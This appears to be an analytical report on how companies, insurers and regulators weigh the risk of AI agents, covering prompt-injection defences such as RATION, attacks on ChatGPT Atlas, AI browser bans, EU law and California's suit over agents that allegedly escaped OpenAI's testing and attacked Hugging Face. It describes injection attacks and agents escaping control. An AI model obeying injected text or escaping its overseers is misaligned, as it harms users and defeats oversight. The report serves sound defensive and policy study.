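A company should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable system. In an example from Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, a manufacturer has several databases that would each cost $100 million if breached. It spends $4 million on one with a 20% chance of a breach, but their formula implies only $3 million for one with an 80% chance. They assume that spending reduces the risk of a breach faster on the more vulnerable database, so the company reaches the point of diminishing returns sooner.

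The 37% limit does not hold in general. The model assumes that spending can bring the risk close to zero but not to zero. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, starts from threats that enough money removes completely and arrives at examples that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but in which the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Without one technical assumption, the best spending can approach 100%.

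Fixed limits on agents can be like this. If a mail rule removed the whole $25,000 expected loss and cost $15,000 a year, including the convenience that users give up, it would be better than the filters, even though it costs 60% of that loss.

Gordon and Loeb's original model also has no attacker who responds to what the defender does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds one and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than the original model recommends.

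### Permissions with a risk budget

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applies a risk budget to an agent's permissions. Researchers at Purdue University and Perplexity, a company that sells AI agents, built a system that keeps a running total of the risk an agent takes during a task.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to process a quote and send an acknowledgement to Alice. A language model turns the request into fixed rules, such as "only Alice may receive email", and matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. That category has a list of permitted tools and limits on the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each limit is set so that 95% of past runs without an attack stayed within it.

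Ordinary software then checks every call the agent proposes. It blocks any call that breaks a fixed rule or uses a tool not on the list. If a call would exceed one of the three limits, the software holds it, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises that limit by half. The running totals can catch attacks that a check on single actions would miss. For example, an injected log entry might make an agent restart a service repeatedly until nobody can use it, even though each restart is allowed.

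On DTap, a benchmark whose attacks come from an automated attacker, RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks under attack. On three other benchmarks, success rates fell from between 47% and 63% to at most 1.4%. RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, where a requested web page was missing, agents responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs without RATION, for instance by probing addresses the user had not asked for, and in none of the runs with it.

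Most of the protection came from the fixed rules. On the telecom tasks in DTap, rules drawn from the user's request cut successful attacks from 42.3% to 14.7%, and the list of tools cut them to 6.4%. The three limits made no further difference there, though on another benchmark they cut the rate from 5.9% to 1.4%. The limits measure how much an agent does, not how much harm it could cause. Sending a contract to a competitor takes a single call, so only a fixed rule is likely to stop it. An agent that keeps insisting can also get past the limits, because they rise each time it insists.

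Two kinds of automated attacker that knew how RATION worked succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time on the telecom tasks, mostly by tampering with the agent's tool descriptions. When Du and colleagues added a check that restored the original descriptions, both rates fell to 1.2%.

### Who bears the loss

In 2001 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that many systems are insecure because the people who could protect them do not bear the losses when they fail. In his example of disputed cash machine withdrawals, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while British customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks became careless, and they spent more on security and suffered more fraud than American banks.

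AI agents can create the same problem. If an assistant leaks customer records, the customers bear much of the harm, but the company chose the assistant and a vendor built it. If a leak costs the company $50,000 and its customers $150,000, and the company counts only its own loss, it will base its security budget on a quarter of the total loss. Lawsuits may shift some of the customers' loss to the company or the vendor.

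A company that wants to buy good protection may also be unable to recognise it. The table shows Du and colleagues' results for RATION and three other defences. MELON runs the agent twice, PI Detector looks for injected text, and Progent checks each tool call against a policy. The first four columns of figures show how often attacks succeeded on each benchmark. The last column shows how many AgentDyn tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

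| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | ASB | DTap | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 53.7% | 46.8% | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| PI Detector | 9.0% | 1.0% | 37.5% | 26.3% | 1.7% |
| MELON | 3.4% | 2.2% | 37.8% | 27.8% | 8.3% |
| Progent | 7.1% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 31.1% | 6.7% |
| RATION | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 63.3% |

If Progent were sold commercially, its vendor could truthfully advertise that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, and a competitor could truthfully say that 31% do. On AgentDyn, PI Detector stops nearly every attack, but it also stops nearly all of the agent's legitimate work. Du and colleagues designed RATION and ran these tests, so their figures for its rivals need checking too.

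In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to describe what can happen when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. They will not pay extra for good ones, so the sellers of good products leave the market.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could help, because an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to find out which safeguards work and to charge less to companies that use them. Until recently, many American companies were insured against AI losses by default, because their policies did not mention AI. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that this default coverage is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI.

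More and more insurers are filing with state regulators to use these exclusions, according to a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that they are also spreading to professional liability policies.

*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. The insurer QBE treats AI as amplifying existing risks. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell separate cover for problems such as a model's false outputs. But cyber policies are usually written for break-ins, and an agent can cause a loss using access its owner gave it. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on.

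Some insurance executives are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. It expects to pay $1 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of paying more than $2.5 million in any year is below one in 10,000. If all the customers use the same model and their claims always occur together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $100 million and otherwise pays nothing. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

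A seller can also take on some of the financial risk that its product fails. Harbor, a startup that monitors companies' agents and blocks harmful actions, plans to put its own money behind the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A buyer can learn more from that promise than from a blocking rate in the seller's own tests. But the startup has just raised $10 million, which would cover only 100 losses of $100,000 even if all of it went on claims, and one flaw in its product could affect every customer at once.

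### Could evidence prove a warning wrong?

Companies and insurers can price a risk properly only if evidence can lower their estimate as well as raise it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation shows it is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. So no observation can refute a claim that some precaution is necessary, and precautions tend to accumulate as new attacks add to the list and nothing is removed. Users who follow the usual advice to have a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi.

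Herley distinguishes between what can happen and what will. A warning that an attacker could hijack an agent is true unless hijacking is impossible, so it does not help anyone decide which risks matter most. A warning that an attacker will hijack the agent is a stronger claim, but if it has no deadline, no attack-free period can refute it. No number of failed emails, including the 6,000 in Irarrázaval's experiment, counts against such a warning.

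Some absolutist claims have the weakness that no evidence could refute them. Schneier's statement that no agentic system is secure against prompt injection is one, if it covers every future attack. Willison's claim that removing any part of the lethal trifecta prevents theft is testable, because a single theft from an agent lacking one part would disprove it. But if his advice also means that any agent with all three parts will eventually leak, no number of years without a leak could disprove that.

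Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks were a real test of Willison's view that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade. The attacks could have failed, but they broke most of the defences they targeted.

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. An absolutist could predict, for example, that a skilled team with a month and 10,000 attempts will get a confidential file out of a particular assistant. If the team fails, the prediction is wrong. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) similarly proposes that security claims develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. A vendor's claim that its model is immune can be tested this way, since one successful attack would disprove it.

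A claim that nobody can refute may still be true, and some precautions are useful only in a disaster. Herley gives the example of lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. He also accepts that leaving out any defence might be an unacceptable risk for very valuable targets.

### Losses that do not average out

In September 2026 Gordon, Loeb and Zhou applied their model to attacks that use AI, and again advised companies to spend generally no more than 37% of the expected loss on cybersecurity. But the University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) lists extreme uncertainty about the chance of a breach and the difficulty of estimating catastrophic losses among the problems the three researchers address. They recommend updating the estimates as new information arrives, which is hard to do for an event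 that has never happened.

Suppose an agent saves a company $100,000 a year but could cause a loss of $10 million. It is worth using if the chance of that loss is below 1% a year. If reasonable estimates of that chance range from 0.01% to 5%, the expected annual loss is anywhere from $1,000 to $500,000, and the company cannot tell from the calculation whether the agent is worth using.

A company can sometimes decide whether to give an agent a permission without knowing the probability of disaster. Suppose letting an agent delete backups would save $10,000 a year in staff time, and losing all the backups would cost $500 million. The permission is worth granting only if the chance of that loss is below 1 in 50,000 a year. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need 150,000 years without a failure to show this from experience alone. Since it can't show that the risk is low enough, and refusing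 costs only $10,000 a year, a fixed prohibition is the rational choice.

An average is also a poor guide when one loss would end the company. Suppose an agent earns a company $100,000 in a good year but has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss that bankrupts it. The average result is a gain of $78,000 a year, yet the company is more likely than not to go bankrupt within 35 years. An insurer could spread that risk across many companies if their losses came at different times, but not if one flaw in a shared model caused losses at all of them at once. If the harm exceeds the company's assets, other people bear the rest.

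*The Iterated Weakest Link* suggests that a defender who would otherwise over-invest can rationally let some attacks succeed. A company can then repair the weaknesses that attackers actually use. This works for a fraudulent refund, but not if the first successful attack destroys the company. A prohibition also has the advantage that the company can lift it later, whereas it cannot take back a leaked file.

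Prohibitions can do harm too. A security tool that is not allowed to consider unfamiliar methods, for example, might miss a vulnerability. Some people argue that when the stakes are high enough, any possibility of an unsafe outcome is intolerable. Amer and colleagues reply that the same concern must apply to the benefits a restriction withholds.

The case for prohibiting an action is therefore strongest when the action could cause irreversible harm, software can recognise the action, and users seldom need it. Deleting backups meets all three conditions. Sending email does not, because users need it every day and can recover from most mistakes. The owner of an email assistant therefore still has to estimate the odds of harm.

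## How do the two framings shape deployment and regulation?

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether people should use ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, even though they had much the same evidence and neither side thought the agent was immune to prompt injection. OpenAI released it in October 2025. By December, the research firm Gartner was advising companies to block it, along with every other AI browser.

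### Release and repair

OpenAI launched Atlas with some limits on what a fooled agent could do. Fortune (2025) describes a "logged out mode", in which the agent browses without the user's credentials, and a "Watch Mode", which keeps the user aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites. Users still posted successful attacks within days. One user hid "copy to clipboard" actions in a web page's buttons, so that an agent clicking one could fill the user's clipboard with the attacker's text.

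In December OpenAI explained how it fixes such vulnerabilities. It uses the automated attacker that got an agent to resign on its user's behalf. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns everything the agent would do, including private reasoning that outsiders never see. The attacker uses this output to revise the injection several times. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that still work and sends the retrained model to every user. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the agent spotted the resignation email after the December update and asked the user what to do.

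This approach makes sense only on the probabilistic view. OpenAI expects each version to have vulnerabilities and hopes to find them before criminals do. It has an advantage because outsiders can't read the agent's reasoning. But its automated attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed, which suggests that people and machines tend to find different attacks, and that people may find some the machine misses.

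OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, will probably never be fully solved. The Decoder calls this comparison misleading. Training people helps against scams because scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, but prompt injection exploits the way language models work, which only the vendor can change. The Decoder argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least implies that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

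The comparison fits some attacks better than others. An office worker would not see instructions written in white text on a white background, but might well believe a forged approval, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies to office workers as much as to agents. The comparison is weakest on scale, because a swindler has to persuade each victim separately, while an email that fools one copy of a model may fool thousands. It also leaves open who should pay for the losses. The cash machine disputes that Ross Anderson described suggest that vendors will take more care if they have to pay.

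The Decoder concludes that agents are hard to justify for banking or confidential documents, and notes that targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than 30% of the time. That rate is for ten attempts, but even the single-attempt rate of 4.7% is far too high for an agent that can transfer money without further checks.

OpenAI leaves part of the security work to users, advising them to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to go through their email and do whatever is needed. This is sound advice, but a user who follows all of it gives up much of the agent's convenience.

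### Advice to abstain

David C of Britain's NCSC says a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards. To judge that risk, he suggests that a team assume an attacker can use every tool the model can use, and ask what the worst result would be.

In his example, a system scores job applications, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it. If the model can only produce a score, the worst outcome is an undeserved interview, which most employers could accept. If the model can also open other applicants' files and send email, the candidate may be able to do both through it. The employer should then remove those tools or do without the model. A team can apply this test without knowing how often attacks succeed, which is useful because few teams can measure that well.

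Gartner went further in *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, advising companies to block the whole category until they could manage the risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists several reasons besides prompt injection. Agents might reason badly and make expensive purchases by mistake, or give away passwords on a phishing site. Employees might also have the browser complete their security training for them. Making a model immune to prompt injection would therefore address only some of Gartner's concerns.

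A ban on AI browsers can reduce risk even if some employees ignore it. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. But suppose 1,000 employees use AI browsers, each posing the same risk, and 100 continue after a ban. The total risk falls unless those 100 now take at least ten times the risk they took before, for example by moving company work to personal accounts that the security team cannot see.

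A larger problem for the ban is that AI browsers are no longer a distinct category of product. OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the closing date for Atlas, according to *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026). But the ChatGPT desktop app now has a browser that can log into accounts and download files, and a second browser runs on OpenAI's servers for agents working remotely. A company that blocked Atlas by name could now have a similar agent inside an app it allows for other reasons. David C's test is easier to apply to these products because it concerns what an agent can do, not what kind of product it is.

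### Pausing and restarting

AI companies have also abstained for short periods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. The first pause lasted two weeks, while staff isolated the training systems better and expanded monitoring. Smaller-scale work then resumed under stricter controls. OpenAI held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the big run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place.

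The delayed release of GPT-6 Astra shows that a capability threshold can serve as a requirement for stronger safeguards rather than a ban on release. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has critical hacking abilities if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this threshold, but it still planned to release the model.

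Those safeguards left some known risk. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model. An absolutist would see that as a reason not to release it. OpenAI treated the model's refusals as one layer of defense among several. It added classifiers and a monitor that can halt a task, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It also warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

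Anthropic paused even though no incident had forced it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

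The estimate that makes the delay look trivial measures only one possible benefit. Six weeks is enough time to close off a network or fix a monitor, and those repairs would still be in place when training started. It is probably too little time to find out how training produces bad motives, which METR has called on companies to investigate. Neither company promised to wait for that answer, let alone for proof that its next model would be safe.

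### "Acceptable" risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act contains both framings. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, regardless of any safeguards. It allows uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring, but regulates their risk.

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to identify the foreseeable risks and reduce them in a fixed order. The provider must first remove or reduce them through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it could not remove, and tell the organisations that will use the system what they need to know. Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds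 chosen in advance.

The Act gives no number for "acceptable", and in most cases the provider decides what is acceptable and checks its own compliance. HSE's bands at least give British factories an upper limit. Without a similar limit, two companies could reach different verdicts on the same hiring system and both believe they had complied.

The system that scores CVs shows how the European test differs from David C's. An employer might accept the occasional undeserved interview because it loses little. The Act treats the system as high-risk because it can harm applicants, including the honest candidate who lost the interview to a cheat. An ordinary email assistant is not on the high-risk list, but a company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. An employer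 that let its email assistant rank job applicants would therefore have to judge the remaining risk itself.

No provider has to make that judgement yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the deadline for most high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the duties. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives 2028 as the year the whole Act will take effect.

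Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for companies to comply. For models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a company that signs the code must write acceptance criteria. The company divides each major risk, such as help with cyberattacks or loss of control over the model, into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. It explains which tiers it considers acceptable and leaves a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it thinks. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

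These criteria are more specific than Article 9 and cover a model while it is still inside the company, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. But the company still sets the thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz's worry about Anthropic's thresholds applies here, since a company whose model has crossed a threshold may find reasons to change that threshold. The AI Office would have to work out whether new evidence or commercial pressure had prompted the change.

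### What American companies told their government

The US government's January 2026 request for information on agent security placed no duties on companies. Perplexity, which sells an AI browser called Comet, published its response as *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper rejects the absolutist standard, stating that computer security has "no perfect solutions, only tradeoffs".

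Operating systems let human users do a great deal of damage if they choose to. Designers could tolerate this because most users mean well, audits and punishment deter many of the rest, and people act slowly. An agent acts at machine speed, and nobody can threaten it with prison. Access that is reasonable for an employee may therefore be unreasonable for an agent working on the employee's behalf, even if the two make mistakes equally often.

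Li and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, starting with filters and training, then a sandbox, and, for the most consequential actions, rules that ordinary software enforces. They also call for benchmarks with adaptive attackers and standards for how one agent may pass its authority to another. One of their examples shows the risk of regulating only the model. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, had a flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's computer after a single click, and the flaw did not involve the language model.

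Perplexity makes Comet, one of the browsers Gartner wanted companies to block, so it has an interest in persuading regulators that nobody can offer absolute security. That claim is true, but it doesn't show how much risk a customer should accept.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, takes a similar position in its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. It recommends deterministic safeguards and says that robust security should not depend on detecting attacks alone. But it adds that these safeguards alone may not balance security with usefulness, so developers may also add classifiers. It suggests that no agent in a higher-risk use should have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, but leaves deployers to weigh this against convenience. It gives the example of an assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox every day.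 Granting and revoking the assistant's permissions each time would be safer but would defeat much of its purpose.

The brief divides responsibility for security among developers, deployers, toolmakers, the sites that agents visit, and users. Each controls something the others don't. But a customer whose records have leaked needs to know which of the five will pay, and when responsibility is shared, each can blame the others. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that asking users to approve actions may create an "illusion of oversight" if they click through without reading.

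### Permission only after agreement

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, starts from the opposite presumption. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

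A safety case also presumes that a system is dangerous, but one company argues for one system, and a board or regulator decides. The statement would stop every developer at once, during development as well as at release, and would take the decision away from the companies. That position is coherent for systems whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

Even so, the statement does not require proof that failure is impossible. Scientists can agree that bridges and vaccines are safe while knowing that they occasionally fail, and they could agree about an AI system on the same basis. The prohibition is absolute only until the evidence convinces most experts.

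The source of that evidence is less clear. Researchers could study weaker models or prove properties of particular components, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that success with weaker systems may not carry over. If they are right, scientists might never agree, and the temporary prohibition would become permanent. Supporters would call this the correct result if nobody knows how to build stronger systems safely, while critics would point to the medicines and discoveries that people went without.

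A ban on developing an ability would also be hard to apply, because a model's abilities may become clear only after training. OpenAI needed weeks of testing after it trained Astra to conclude that the model had critical hacking abilities. Governments would probably have to limit something they can observe beforehand, such as the computing power a company uses for training, which would sometimes block harmless models.

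### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could exploit.

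According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards into its public products but deliberately leaves them out while it trains and tests models. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its testing as strictly controlled. OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

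California's other main accusation is that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Johnson also reports that nonprofits such as METR have told Congress that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them.

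OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

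The first part of this reply may not help OpenAI much, because if every lab knew about the problem before July, the attack was easier to foresee. OpenAI has also said that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. That shows it had effective protection available, which supports the state's complaint that OpenAI had switched it off. OpenAI had a reason to do so, since a test of what a model can do reveals little if the model refuses to try. The dispute is likely to depend on whether the test environment was strong enough to make up for the missing safeguards, and on what OpenAI knew about the environment's weaknesses.

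California's complaint fits the probabilistic framing. It refers to "adequate" protection and to warnings that OpenAI should have heeded, and it does not demand proof that AI agents can never escape. A company could lose such a case even if no precaution would have made an escape impossible, and it could win after a serious accident if its precautions had been reasonable.

The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalty would be only $400,000. The court might count differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled, but the changes it orders could easily matter more than the penalty.

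### Writing the error rate into the rule

After harm occurs, a court decides what counted as adequate. Amer and colleagues propose that rules settle more of this beforehand. When no guard can enforce a rule exactly, they recommend that lawmakers write it as a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use and against a stated adversary, and specify who reviews the mistakes.

Suppose a regulator wants an email assistant never to give its user a misleading summary. Software cannot check this reliably, so the regulator could write instead:

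- On ordinary business mail, at most one summary in 10,000 may mislead the user about something important.
- When five experienced testers have a week, a copy of the assistant and its full instructions, at most one of their emails in 1,000 may produce a misleading summary.
- The assistant may hold back at most one legitimate message in 500.
- A named manager reviews errors of each kind and can suspend the assistant.

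This rule is more useful than a ban on misleading summaries that every vendor breaks and nobody enforces, because it sets a test that a vendor can fail. By the 3/*n* rule, meeting the second clause would take about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. Attempts are not independent when testers learn from their failures, so the regulator would also have to say how to count attempts. The third clause matters because a vendor could otherwise satisfy the first two by blocking nearly everything.

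The stated adversary will also go out of date, as Gray Swan's automated attacker did once the firm had trained a stronger version. If a rule named the old attacker, a model's certificate would still be valid but would be very weak evidence that the model could resist the new one. Regulators would need to update the adversary regularly, perhaps every few months, and vendors would complain, with some justification, that the requirements kept changing.

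A law that leaves "acceptable" undefined still allows some failures and lets each company decide how many, so anyone who objects that a published error rate is a licence to do harm could say the same of that law.

A regulator does not need an error rate for a rule that software can enforce exactly, such as a ban on sending the contracts folder's files outside the company.

### How each answer becomes an excuse

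Amer and colleagues accuse people on both sides of using their position to avoid responsibility. A vendor can say that prompt injection has no cure, sell an assistant with unlimited access to the user's mail, and treat every leak as bad luck. But knowing that attackers will sometimes fool the model gives the vendor a stronger reason to limit what the model can do, as David C concludes.

Opponents of AI agents can also misuse impossibility results by claiming that a theorem requires a ban. Amer and colleagues insist that their theorem doesn't show that any technology must be prohibited. Showing that would take evidence about how often a system fails, how much harm follows, and what people lose without it. An employer that bans an email assistant because no defence is perfect should be able to explain why it is better to have a clerk answer the mail, since clerks also fall for scams.

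The term "residual risk" can be misused in a different way. A company might apply it to an ordinary risk that it took by leaving out an affordable safeguard or switching one off. If California's allegations are true, the danger from OpenAI's tests in July was of this kind. A customer can check for this by asking the vendor which precautions it considered and rejected, as HSE's inspectors did with chemical plants.

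Companies can also pass the remaining risk to whoever clicks "approve". Amer and colleagues argue that an approver needs enough information and time to judge a request, and the authority to refuse it. An employee who has to approve 300 messages a day, with a few seconds for each and a manager asking about delays, has none of these. If one of those messages leaks data, the company will still have a record that a person authorised it.
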